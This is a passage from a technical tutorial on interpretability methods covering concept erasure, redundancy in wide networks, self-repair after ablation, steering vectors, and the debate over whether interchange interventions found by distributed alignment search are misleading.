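- It equalises averages only over the whole set of inputs. If a unit equals the class at even positions in a string and its opposite at odd positions, the overall averages can match while the class is perfectly readable at every position. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly distinguishes erasure over all inputs from erasure within each subgroup.
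- It leaves more nonlinear information than INLP does, simply because it leaves more dimensions. If accuracy survives, later layers may be using that information.

Removing a random subspace of $K-1$ dimensions is a weak comparison here, just as random directions are a weak comparison for an interchange. A stricter comparison would remove the mean differences for an unrelated property with the same number of classes. SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that preserves the activations' covariance with the task label, does not help when the task label is the property being removed.

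### Probes that use every copy

A researcher can also train a single probe to use all the copies at once instead of repeating the fit. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) does this with *dropout*, which sets a random share $\alpha$ of the probe's inputs to zero at each training step. A probe that relies on one copy then fails whenever that copy is missing.

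For a linear probe on $h = (y, y)$ with $y = \pm 1$, it is easy to calculate the effect. If dropout scales up the remaining inputs by $1/(1-\alpha)$ to compensate, the expected squared error is

$$(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\big(w_1^2 + w_2^2\big) .$$

Without dropout, any two weights that add up to 1 are equally good. With dropout at $\alpha = 0.4$, the minimum is at $w_1 = w_2 = 0.375$. The probe's direction is now the diagonal, and ablating it removes the class from both copies.

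Tucker and colleagues first looked for redundancy in models based on BERT by estimating how much information each half of the activation vector contains about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. For the original BERT, they estimated 2.2 and 2.6 nats for the halves and 2.7 for the whole vector, so most of the information was in both halves. Their method gives a lower bound, so the true figure for the whole vector could be higher and the overlap smaller.

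They then edited activations until a probe predicted a different grammatical structure, and measured the change in the model's answers. One test used sentences such as "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall", where the missing verb is singular or plural depending on the structure. Editing with an ordinary probe for tree depth had little effect on BERT's choice of verb, but a dropout probe had a large effect. In a version of BERT trained to answer questions, ordinary probes gave small or noisy effects and dropout probes gave clearer ones. Dropout made the probes less accurate, so choosing the most accurate probe would have hidden these effects.

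Edits towards the correct structure also improved the question-answering model's answers to grammatically difficult questions, which is good evidence that the model uses this information. The comparison between probes is less certain, because some of the larger effects may come from larger edits. Tucker and colleagues stopped each edit when the probe reached a set loss, not when the activations had moved a set distance.

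In two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no probe had an effect. That result is hard to interpret because the models gave the same answer to every sentence pair in the main test.

### Later layers that compensate

A network can also keep its accuracy because later layers compensate for the ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often made up for part of the loss. The model had been trained without dropout, so dropout could not explain the compensation, as it otherwise might have.

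In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads, which move information between tokens, in several model families. They found the same effect on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overcompensating for the removed head.

One cause they identified is the final normalisation step, which needs no backup mechanism. Suppose two perpendicular directions both support the correct class, with coordinates 6 and 8, and the model divides the activation vector by its length, 10. Their contributions are 0.6 and 0.8, or 1.4 in total. Removing the first direction reduces the length to 8, so the second now contributes 1. The total falls by 0.4 instead of 0.6.

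Removed information can also return from elsewhere in the network. In a transformer, removing class information from one token's activations leaves it in the other tokens' activations, and later attention layers can copy it back. Sanghavi changed only the depth coordinate in a vision transformer and found that when the change was made in an early layer, less than 5% of it remained two layers later. Sanghavi takes this as evidence that later layers partly recompute depth. Another possible explanation is that probes at different layers use different directions.

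Refitting probes at later layers can show whether the class has become predictable again. To prevent this, *LEACE* introduces *concept scrubbing*, which erases a property at every layer. The method fits an erasure at the first layer, applies it, runs the next layer on the changed activations, and fits again. Fitting every erasure on the unchanged network could miss information that takes a new form after an earlier erasure.

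Scrubbing part-of-speech information from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces left it at 0.69. An older method, which ignores correlations between units and doesn't preserve the average activation, raised the loss to 3.24. That is worse than the 2.90 obtained by predicting each token from its frequency alone. The method of removal can matter as much as the number of dimensions removed.

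The table combines the two measurements. A "large" loss means one well above the loss from suitable control directions.

| New probe at the ablated layer | Loss in task accuracy | What it can mean | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still accurate | Large | The output depends on the removed direction, but the class is still in the layer | Remove the span of the mean differences |
| Still accurate | Near zero | The direction is unused, another copy is enough, or later layers compensate | Try an interchange along the direction; refit probes at later layers |
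| At chance | Large | The network needs the linearly readable class information or something removed with it; expected if only a linear output layer follows | Restore the class information; repeat at an earlier layer |
| At chance | Near zero | The network uses a nonlinear form of the class or gets it by another path | Fit a nonlinear probe; check other tokens and later layers |
| Either | No larger than with control directions | The loss isn't specific to the class | Remove fewer dimensions, or use LEACE |

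## Why wide networks hold many separating directions

After Jiang removed a probe's direction, a refitted probe could nearly always detect the class again, even in networks with only 128 units per layer. Many networks have thousands of units per layer, and a layer with more units than its task needs can carry the same class information many times, which creates many directions that separate the classes.

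### Averaging noisy copies

Suppose a layer has $m = 100$ units, and each one equals the class plus its own noise:

$$h_i = y + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $y = \pm 1$ and the noise is Gaussian, independent between units, and has a standard deviation of 3. Averaging $k$ units leaves the class signal unchanged and reduces the noise to $3/\sqrt{k}$. The error is therefore $\Phi(-\sqrt{k}/3)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

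| Units averaged | Error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36.9% |
| 25 | 4.8% |
| 50 | 0.9% |
| 99 | 0.046% |
| 100 | 0.043% |

Any 50 units classify more than 99% of inputs correctly, and removing one unit from the full set makes almost no difference.

The best direction is the diagonal, which gives every unit the same weight. A direction at an angle $\varphi$ to the diagonal has an error of $\Phi(-\sqrt{m}\cos\varphi/3)$, so directions 30 degrees away have an error of only 0.2%, and two of them can be 60 degrees apart.

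Two directions that separate the classes well can even be perpendicular. The average of the first 50 units and the average of the last 50 share no units, so their directions have a cosine of zero, but each has an error of only 0.9%. Their coordinates have a correlation of 0.85 across inputs because both vary mostly with the class. A low cosine between two probes is therefore poor evidence that they capture different information.

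The number of good perpendicular directions is limited because the squares of their cosines with the diagonal can't add up to more than 1. A layer with 100 units can have four perpendicular directions with an error of 4.8% each, and a layer with 1,000 units can have 40.

These copies also make interchanges harder to interpret. Suppose the network answers with the sign of the average of all 100 units. We take a base input of class −1 and replace its value along the direction that averages the first 25 units with the value from a source input of class +1. The overall average moves from about −1 to about −0.5, so the answer changes only about 5% of the time. A count of changed answers would barely reveal the output's dependence on these 25 units, even though it depends on them as much as on any others.

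*Weight decay*, a penalty on squared weights during training, encourages the output layer to use all the copies. A total weight of $c$ adds $c^2$ to the penalty if it's all on one unit, but only $c^2/m$ if spread evenly over $m$ units. This doesn't explain why earlier layers would produce copies.

### Copies in the last hidden layer

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found something close to this kind of averaging in image classifiers. They kept a random subset of units in the last hidden layer, set the rest to zero, and measured the test error without retraining anything. They repeated this for 500 random subsets of each size in three networks:

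- a fully connected network with 512 units in its last hidden layer, which classified MNIST digits as odd or even;
- a convolutional network with 512 units, trained on CIFAR-10;
- a convolutional network with 1,024 units, trained on CIFAR-100, the version with a hundred classes.

Above a certain size, a random subset of units had about the same test error as a complete network of that width and classified almost all the training images correctly. Doimo and colleagues call such a subset a *clone*. Clones needed about 50, 100 and 200 units in the three networks, so the layers could hold about ten, five and five non-overlapping clones. These counts are rough, since the paper's appendix gives clone sizes of 64 and 128 for the two convolutional networks.

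The best evidence that clones are copies comes from a linear regression that predicted the whole layer from one clone. It explained nearly all the variance, and its errors were almost uncorrelated between units. Doimo and colleagues also point out that the test error of a subset of $k$ units approached that of an ensemble of 20 networks at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{k}$ as $k$ grew. This is weaker evidence because, although averaging shrinks independent noise at that rate, the error in the 100-unit example falls much faster than the noise.

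Clones appeared only in networks trained with weight decay to zero training error. On CIFAR-10, the full network reached zero training error after about 160 passes through the data, and subsets of 128 and 256 units reached it during the next 20. Two saved versions of a network can thus have the same training accuracy but different amounts of redundancy, and ablations may affect them differently.

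A layer wide enough to have many redundant units on one task may have few on another. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet had no clones, even when its last hidden layer had 8,192 units, four times the usual number. This network still misclassified about 8% of its training images, and half of its units weren't enough to reconstruct the other half.

A layer's own width also doesn't reliably predict how many separating directions it holds. When Doimo and colleagues fixed the last hidden layer at 128 units and widened the layers before it, 16 randomly chosen units were enough to classify over 99.5% of the training images correctly. Widening only the last layer of a narrow network did not improve its test error, and they report that it did not make the layer redundant. The 2025 thesis *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* presents these results again, but it isn't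 an independent replication.

### Prunable units and redundant units

Removing a unit can change a network's output even if the unit is a copy of another. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, call units *prunable* if removing them barely changes the output, and *redundant* if their activations are a linear combination of other units' activations. They prove that a network can have either kind without the other. The table gives small examples in which the output is always $y = \pm 1$ and $n$ is noise unrelated to the class.

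| Activations | Output weights | Is there a prunable unit? | Is there a redundant unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(y, y)$ | $(1, 0)$ | Yes, unit 2 | Yes |
| $(y, n)$ | $(1, 0)$ | Yes, unit 2 | No |
| $(y, y)$ | $(5, -4)$ | No | Yes |

In the last row, removing unit 1 leaves an output of $-4y$, which has the wrong sign for every input. This ablation would make unit 1 look indispensable, although unit 2 is an exact copy. Removing unit 2 leaves $5y$, which has the right sign but is five times too large.

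Casper and colleagues varied the width of several image classifiers from a quarter to four times the usual width. They measured prunability by removing random units until 20% of the network's answers had changed. To measure redundancy, they counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in a layer, and treated any units beyond that number as redundant.

When the width doubled, the number of prunable units and the number of redundant units each more than doubled, with two exceptions. The number of other units usually grew too. For example, if 40 of 100 units are redundant and doubling the width multiplies that number by 2.5, the wider layer has 100 redundant units and 100 that aren't redundant, up from 60. Wider networks therefore may not just be narrow networks with extra copies of the same units.

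Redundant units also more than doubled in networks that had memorised random labels, so redundancy doesn't show that a network has learned something that applies to new inputs. How Casper and colleagues set the initial weights affected which kind of unit became more common. Weight decay and other explicit regularisers made only a modest difference, whereas clones had disappeared without weight decay.

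The two papers don't necessarily contradict each other on this point, because their measures differ. A clone has to work with the existing output weights and fit nearly all the training data. Casper and colleagues' redundancy measure requires only that a few components explain most of the variance. It also discards the remaining 5% of the variance, which might contain class information that the network uses.

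### Probes on random subsets

Random subsets of units look more capable when a researcher fits a new probe to them. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) fitted linear probes to random subsets of the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a probe on 20% of the units, about 410, came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe on the whole layer.

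The number of units they could discard depended on the task. The table gives the share they could discard while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

| Network | Units | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers, 102 classes | Pets, 37 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT S-16) | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
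| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

Comparing different architectures doesn't isolate the effect of width, so Nanda and colleagues also trained versions of ResNet50 with narrower last hidden layers. Redundancy fell steadily as the layer narrowed. When the layer had only eight units, the probe needed more than 90% of them to come close to the full layer's accuracy. Training with dropout, or with a penalty on correlations between units, barely affected redundancy.

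These results are compatible with Doimo and colleagues' failure to find clones in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, because the tests were different. Doimo and colleagues kept the network's own output weights and tested it on ImageNet's thousand classes, while Nanda and colleagues fitted new probes for other tasks, most of them with far fewer classes. The probe results show that many subsets contain enough information to separate these classes, but they do not show that the network would give the right answers using any of those subsets.

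Two other results show where the averaging example is too simple. Probes on random subsets of units did much better than probes on the same number of random projections, which mix all the units. In the averaging example, the two should do about equally well, so real units are probably not just equally noisy copies of one signal. When dropping units lowered accuracy, the loss was concentrated in a few classes. Average accuracy may hide a large loss like this, so accuracy after an ablation is worth reporting for each class.

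### Single units that respond to one class

A single unit is also a direction, and early work on interpretability paid special attention to units that respond mostly to one class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such units matter more to the output. They measured a unit's *class selectivity* as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}} ,$$

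where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. For activations that can't be negative, the index runs from 0 to 1. A unit that averages 6 on images of 8s and 2 on other digits has a selectivity of 0.5.

Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time and compared the increase in the network's loss with each unit's selectivity. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the rank correlation was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to increase the loss less. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers. In later layers, selectivity and the increase in loss were unrelated.

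They also removed units cumulatively, in random order, from networks trained on real labels and from networks trained on partly random ones. Random labels force a network to memorise individual images, and the networks trained on them lost training accuracy much faster as units were removed. Among 200 networks trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images were also more robust to ablation than the five that did worst. Ablation results from one network may therefore not apply to another with the same architecture and training data.

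Dropout did not remove this difference. Training with dropout can give a network just enough copies to tolerate losing the fraction of units that dropout removes. In networks that had memorised random labels, accuracy began to fall soon after ablation removed more than that fraction.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that ablating single units can't show whether selectivity matters, because other units may carry the same information. So they changed selectivity during training by subtracting $\alpha$ times the average selectivity from the loss. A positive $\alpha$ encouraged selective units, and a negative one discouraged them.

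In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, lowering the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Lowering it to 0.12 left accuracy at about the original 51.6%. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, a 20-fold reduction in selectivity lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. Encouraging selectivity always reduced accuracy, which fell to about 25% in the ResNet18 when selectivity was strongly encouraged.

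So these networks don't need highly selective single units. They could still need class-separating directions, because a combination of unselective units can separate the classes. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective linear combinations of units. Discouraging selectivity in single units also lowered the selectivity of these combinations, but hardly at all in the last two convolutional layers. One would expect this so close to a linear output layer.

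The index is also a poor measure of separation, because it ignores the spread within each class. A unit that averages 11 for one class and 10 for the rest has a selectivity of only 0.05, but if its standard deviation within each class is 0.1, it separates that class from the others almost perfectly. Adding a positive constant to a unit's activation lowers its selectivity without changing how well it separates the classes.

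### Pruning with LDA

Pruning experiments that use LDA to choose which units to keep appear to support the opposite view, that the units that matter are those that separate the classes well. In *Efficient Gender Classification Using a Deep LDA-Pruned Net* (2017), a face classifier kept only four units in its last convolutional layer. After retraining, its accuracy was comparable to the original network's. At some levels of pruning, accuracy rose by less than 0.8%.

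*Task dependent Deep LDA pruning of neural networks* (2018) extends the method to other tasks. It scores units in the last hidden layer by Fisher's criterion, traces the useful ones back through earlier layers, and removes the rest. Scoring units separately makes sense if their noise is independent. For two classes, the Fisher ratio of the best combination is then

$$\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta = \sum_i \frac{\Delta_i^2}{\sigma_i^2} ,$$

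where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the class averages for unit $i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ is its variance within each class. Each unit then adds its own share to the total. The 2018 paper reports that correlations between units in the last hidden layer were indeed small, once inactive units and duplicates were set aside.

Scoring units separately can be misleading when their noise is correlated. In the earlier two-unit example, unit 2 has the same average in both classes, so its score is zero, but removing it would raise the error from 1.1% to 15.9%. Separate scores also can't show which units are copies of each other. In the 100-unit example, every unit has the same expected score, so choosing the top 25 would be no better than choosing 25 at random.

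Successful pruning and retraining shows that the remaining units contain enough information for the task, but not that the original network relied on them. If a layer holds two copies of the class information and the output uses only the second, a researcher could prune the second, retrain the output layer on the first, and still get perfect accuracy. Pruning also doesn't show that the discarded units were unused, because retraining can make up for their loss.

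A fair comparison would keep a random set of units of the same size and retrain the network in the same way. Random subsets do well in wide layers, so LDA's advantage may be small unless the pruning is severe. Testing both sets before retraining would also give a better idea of what the original network used.

*Grow-Push-Prune* (2020) adds LDA terms to the training objective to concentrate class separation in a few units before pruning. In a network trained this way, LDA is more likely to find the units the output depends on, but this result doesn't carry over to networks trained without these terms.

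### Different weights, same outputs

Redundancy also means that different weights can give exactly the same outputs. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this *degeneracy* and argue that it hides a network's structure. Its three sources are linear dependence between the activations in a layer, linear dependence between the gradients that reach the layer, and units that switch on for the same inputs.

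To see how dependent activations create this freedom, suppose that $a \cdot h = 0$ for every input. Adding any multiple of $a$ to a later unit's weights then leaves that unit's input unchanged. For $h = (y, y)$, the vector $a = (1, -1)$ has this property. Starting from output weights of $(0, 1)$ and adding $c$ times $a$ gives

$$(c,\; 1 - c) .$$

If two units have equal activations on every real input, the weights $(0, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(5, -4)$ all give the same output on those inputs. More generally, if a layer has $d$ units but its activations on real inputs span only $r$ dimensions, and the next layer has $n$ units, then $n(d - r)$ independent changes to the weights between them leave the next layer's output on those inputs unchanged. With 512 units, 100 dimensions and 10 logits, there are 4,120 such changes.

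An ablation distinguishes these networks only because it produces activations, such as $(0, y)$, that no real input produces. Its result is correct for the ablated network's weights, but another network that matches its output on every input could respond very differently to the same ablation.

The part of the readout that lies in the span of the activations is still well determined. In this example, real activations vary only along the diagonal, and every weight vector $(c, 1-c)$ has the same projection onto it, $(0.5, 0.5)$. Before comparing a fitted direction with the output weights, a researcher can project both onto the span of the activations to remove differences that don't affect the output on real inputs.

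In trained networks, activations are usually only approximately dependent, so the researcher has to decide how small a change in the output to ignore. Bushnaq and colleagues call choosing this tolerance an open problem, and suggest that it could be based on the variation between networks trained from different seeds. They also propose the *interaction basis*, a set of axes designed to stay the same under the weight changes that dependent activations or gradients allow.

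### Hundreds of perpendicular steering vectors

Steering can produce an even longer list of directions than probing. In one language model, more than 800 steering vectors at layer 8, all perpendicular to one another, made the model write code, though the vectors found last did so less reliably. By layer 16, the changes these vectors caused were nearly parallel, whereas those caused by random vectors were not.

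This doesn't require 800 separate mechanisms for writing code. Suppose the behaviour depends on a single direction $u$ at layer 8, and each steering vector has a small component along it. Because the vectors are perpendicular, the squares of their cosines with $u$ add up to at most 1. If the cosines are all equal, none can exceed

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{800}} \approx 0.035 .$$

A vector with that cosine would need to be about 28 times as long as a vector along $u$ to have the same effect.

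One way to test this explanation is to average 100 of these vectors and rescale the result to the length of one of them. If the cosines are equal and the effect is linear, the rescaled average should have ten times the effect of a single vector. If averaging weakens the effect instead, the vectors probably work in different ways. It would also help to compare the vectors with the difference between average activations on code and on ordinary prose.

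### Choosing what to test and report

Because many directions can separate the classes almost equally well, a researcher should usually test a subspace as well as a single direction. One way is to start with the best direction, add others that separate the classes, and plot the effect of an interchange against the number of dimensions. In the 100-unit example, an interchange on 25 units changes few answers, but an interchange along the diagonal nearly always gives the source's answer. The control subspace should have the same number of dimensions as the tested one and, as with single directions, match its variance.

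Repeating the analysis on networks with other widths and random seeds also helps. Units and axes don't correspond between separately trained networks, so comparing the fitted vectors directly is meaningless. Researchers can instead run the same inputs through both networks and compare the inputs' coordinates along the fitted directions, or compare the effects of the same type of intervention. If an ablation does much more damage in a narrow network than in a wide one, redundancy in the wide network is a plausible reason, but the two networks may also have learned different solutions.

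Pruning the network first can make an ablation easier to interpret, because it leaves fewer redundant directions to compensate for the one removed. The pruned network should give the same answers as the original, including the same mistakes, since two networks with equal accuracy can work differently. Pruning without retraining is safer, because retraining may make the network depend on a direction it didn't use before. Any direction found in the pruned network still needs an interchange test in the original.

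Finally, a researcher can report the whole set of directions that perform about equally well. Fitting the same estimator to many random halves of the units, or with several penalties and samples, gives a range of directions. The researcher can then compare their accuracy, coordinates and intervention effects. If the coordinates and effects are similar, the choice of direction matters little. If accuracy is similar but the effects are very different, reporting only the best probe would mislead readers about what the network uses. Most direct measurements of redundancy come from image classifiers studied between 2018 and 2023, so researchers working on newer or larger models need to measure it themselves.

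## When a successful intervention misleads

An interchange that changes the output as predicted is usually the best evidence that a network uses a direction. But it can also succeed by linking a direction that separates the classes to one that changes the output, even though the network itself never links them. A wide layer contains many such pairs, and a method that searches for effective interventions can find them.

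### A coordinate that is always zero

Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is the class, −1 or 1, and no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every input, and the network outputs its value. The network therefore outputs 0 for both classes.

Let the base be $(-1, 0)$ and the source $(1, 0)$. An interchange along the first axis gives $(1, 0)$, and the output stays at 0 because nothing reads that coordinate. An interchange along the second axis replaces 0 with 0. Now take $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The base's coordinate along $v$ is $-1/\sqrt{2}$ and the source's is $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the interchange adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1,1)$:

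$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1) .$$

The output is now 1, the source's class. If we swap the base and source, the result is $(0, -1)$ and the output is −1. A researcher who saw only these two results would conclude that the network reads the class from the diagonal, although its output never depends on the class.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, put the same mechanism inside a network that does its task. For an input $x$, the hidden units are $h = (x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Unit 3 carries the signal. But an interchange along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ with a source input $x'$ gives

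$$h' = \left(\frac{x + x'}{2},\; \frac{x' - x}{2},\; x\right),$$

and the output is $(x' - x) + x = x'$. An interchange on unit 3 has exactly the same result. Makelov and colleagues call unit 1 *causally disconnected*, because no value of it affects the output. They call unit 2 *dormant*, because it could change the output but doesn't vary among real inputs.

### A dormant pathway in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave something to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name, here "John", came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name.

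The layer-8 MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately, lies between these heads. Its output weights turn 3,072 hidden activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on the MLP's output. These dimensions form the *null space* of the output weights. The earlier research had found that this MLP contributed little to the task.

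Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to fit one direction for name order in the MLP's hidden units and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on sentences with new names and wording. The table shows how much the logit gap between the right and wrong name fell, as a percentage of the original gap. A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

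| What the interchange replaced | Fall in the logit gap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: whole activation vector | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP: fitted direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: fitted direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: null-space part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: whole activation vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: fitted direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
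| Residual stream: fitted direction without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing only the component along the MLP direction nearly halved the gap, but replacing the whole MLP vector slightly widened it. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when its null-space part, which can't affect the output by itself, was removed. That part also separated the two name orders much more clearly than the rest of the direction. The three-unit network showed a similar pattern. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the same test, and it had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-copying heads were most sensitive.

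Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating parts of a transformer. The MLP's output weights have full rank, so some change to the hidden units will produce any desired change in the output. The null space of those weights, which has three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions, will usually contain a direction that separates the classes. Adding that direction to the change that produces the desired output gives a direction that passes the interchange test. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream instead, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token must pass through it.

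### Whether to call it an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call these directions *interpretability illusions*. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think the directions reflect how the network represents information.

Part of the disagreement is about the choice of axes. The output of the three-unit network can also be written as

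$$2h_2 + h_3 = (h_1 + h_2) + (h_2 - h_1) + h_3 ,$$

which on real inputs is $x - x + x$. In this description, the direction across units 1 and 2 does carry $x$ to the output, and another direction cancels it. Wu and colleagues see a network that copies its input in two ways. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this small network, because rotating the hidden layer would exchange the roles of the directions.

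They still think cancellation is an unlikely explanation for GPT-2, because it would have to occur in nearly every MLP between two communicating parts. Their most persuasive evidence is that they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. Training can't have built a mechanism for name order into random weights.

Wu and colleagues mainly argue that a direction can be faithful even if part of it lies in a null space. Earlier layers may write the class into several units, and later layers may read only some of them. Suppose two units both equal the class and the output depends on only one. The diagonal between them still describes how activations vary with the class, although half of it doesn't affect the output. The GPT-2 direction is suspicious because most of its effect depends on its null-space part, not merely because it has one.

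Wu and colleagues argue that even this test can reject a good direction, such as unit 3 of the small network. The component of unit 3 along the output weights $(0, 2, 1)$ is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Using this vector in the interchange formula changes the output by only $0.2(x' - x)$, or 20% of the original effect. With $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

But the formula requires a unit vector, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ has length 0.45. Wu and colleagues mention that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale the vector to length 1, but they wrongly state that this makes the loss larger. Rescaling raises the effect retained by the direction across units 1 and 2 from 40% to 100%. So the test can't detect the misleading direction in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' distrust of the test, but not their example. The test fails here because the network's single output depends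 on only one direction, so the part of every fitted direction that affects the output lies along that same direction. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so a direction there doesn't pass automatically.

They also object that an intervention that changes 4.2% of answers shows nothing, since the model gets 91.6% of them right. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the logit gap without changing any answer. But the average gap in GPT-2 was 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Nearly halving it lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect for one direction in one MLP.

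Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts in GPT2-XL. One such direction might make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A direction fitted to one pair only has to produce one answer, so many directions will work, and few are likely to apply to other facts. Makelov and colleagues should have fitted each direction to many pairs and tested it on separate ones.

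The two groups agree on most of the measurements. In Wu and colleagues' own run, DAS changed about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. For understanding what GPT-2 does on ordinary sentences, the result for the whole MLP vector matters more than whether the effect is called an "illusion". If two contributions always cancel on real inputs, an interchange that separates them produces a state the network doesn't enter by itself.

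### Harmless and harmful departures

An interchange along the misleading direction sets unit 2 to a value that no real input produces. Grant and colleagues call such a departure from natural activations harmless if later computation ignores it, as when it lies in the null space of the next layer's weights. A departure outside the null space can also be harmless. Suppose two coordinates are equal on every real input, and later layers use only the sign of the second. An interchange that turns $(4, 4)$ into $(4, 1)$ produces a combination that no real input does, but the output stays the same.

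A *pernicious* departure activates a pathway that is silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues' example has four activations and three later units:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) \\
u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5) \\
u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}$$

The network answers A if the sum of the three is positive. Class A contains $(1,0,1,0)$, which activates $u_1$, and $(0,1,1,0)$, which activates $u_2$. Class B contains $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, which activate none of the three. No natural input activates $u_3$.

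The difference of means from B to A is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to the first B input gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and the answer changes to A, as predicted. But $u_1$ and $u_2$ are still zero, and the whole change comes from $u_3$, which plays no part in recognising real members of class A.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving the changed activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations and checking whether the answer stays the same. Here the answer changes, but the nearest mixture is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, the average of class A, which the network doesn't classify as A either. The second B input also fails the check, although steering it activates only $u_1$, a unit that class A uses. Failing this check is therefore weak evidence of a hidden pathway unless the network classifies the mixture correctly. Comparing which units are active before and after the intervention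 identifies the problem more directly.

A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and a context value. With natural activations, the network produces C only when the context value exceeds 1.25. Steering the first B input lowers this threshold to 0.75. An experimenter who tested only contexts below 0.75 would see the intended answer every time.

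To reduce departures, they add a penalty to DAS that grows with the distance between the changed activation and the average natural activation with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced this distance without lowering the share of successful interchanges. In a small synthetic classifier, directions fitted using only a version of the penalty transferred better to a separate group of classes. They warn that a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway.

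They also stress that a hidden pathway undermines the claim that the network uses a direction on ordinary inputs, but not the weaker claim that the direction can control the output.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

DAS only rotates the activation space before the swap, but a more flexible *alignment map* could also stretch or bend it, as long as the change is reversible. More flexibility makes it easier to find information that a network stores in a complicated form, but it makes a successful swap less informative. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier paper, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), showed that unrestricted nonlinear maps can match any network to any algorithm. Grant and colleagues add that this result depends on several assumptions, including a sufficiently powerful map.

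For example, suppose a lookup table converts each image's activation vector into a pair consisting of a label, 0 for a 3 or 1 for an 8, and a code unique to that image. Image 17 is a 3, so its pair is (0, code 17). An interchange with an 8 changes the label and produces (1, code 17). No real image has this pair, so the table can convert it back into any unused activation vector that the network classifies as an 8. If the table does this for every image, every interchange succeeds.

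The first entry in this construction doesn't have to be the digit. It could record whether the image's file number is odd, and the interchange would then make file numbers appear to control the answer. The construction needs only distinct activations for distinct images and enough activation vectors that produce each answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs. Testing on new pairs can reveal a map that memorised its training pairs, but not one that applies the same construction to every possible input.

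### Parasite features

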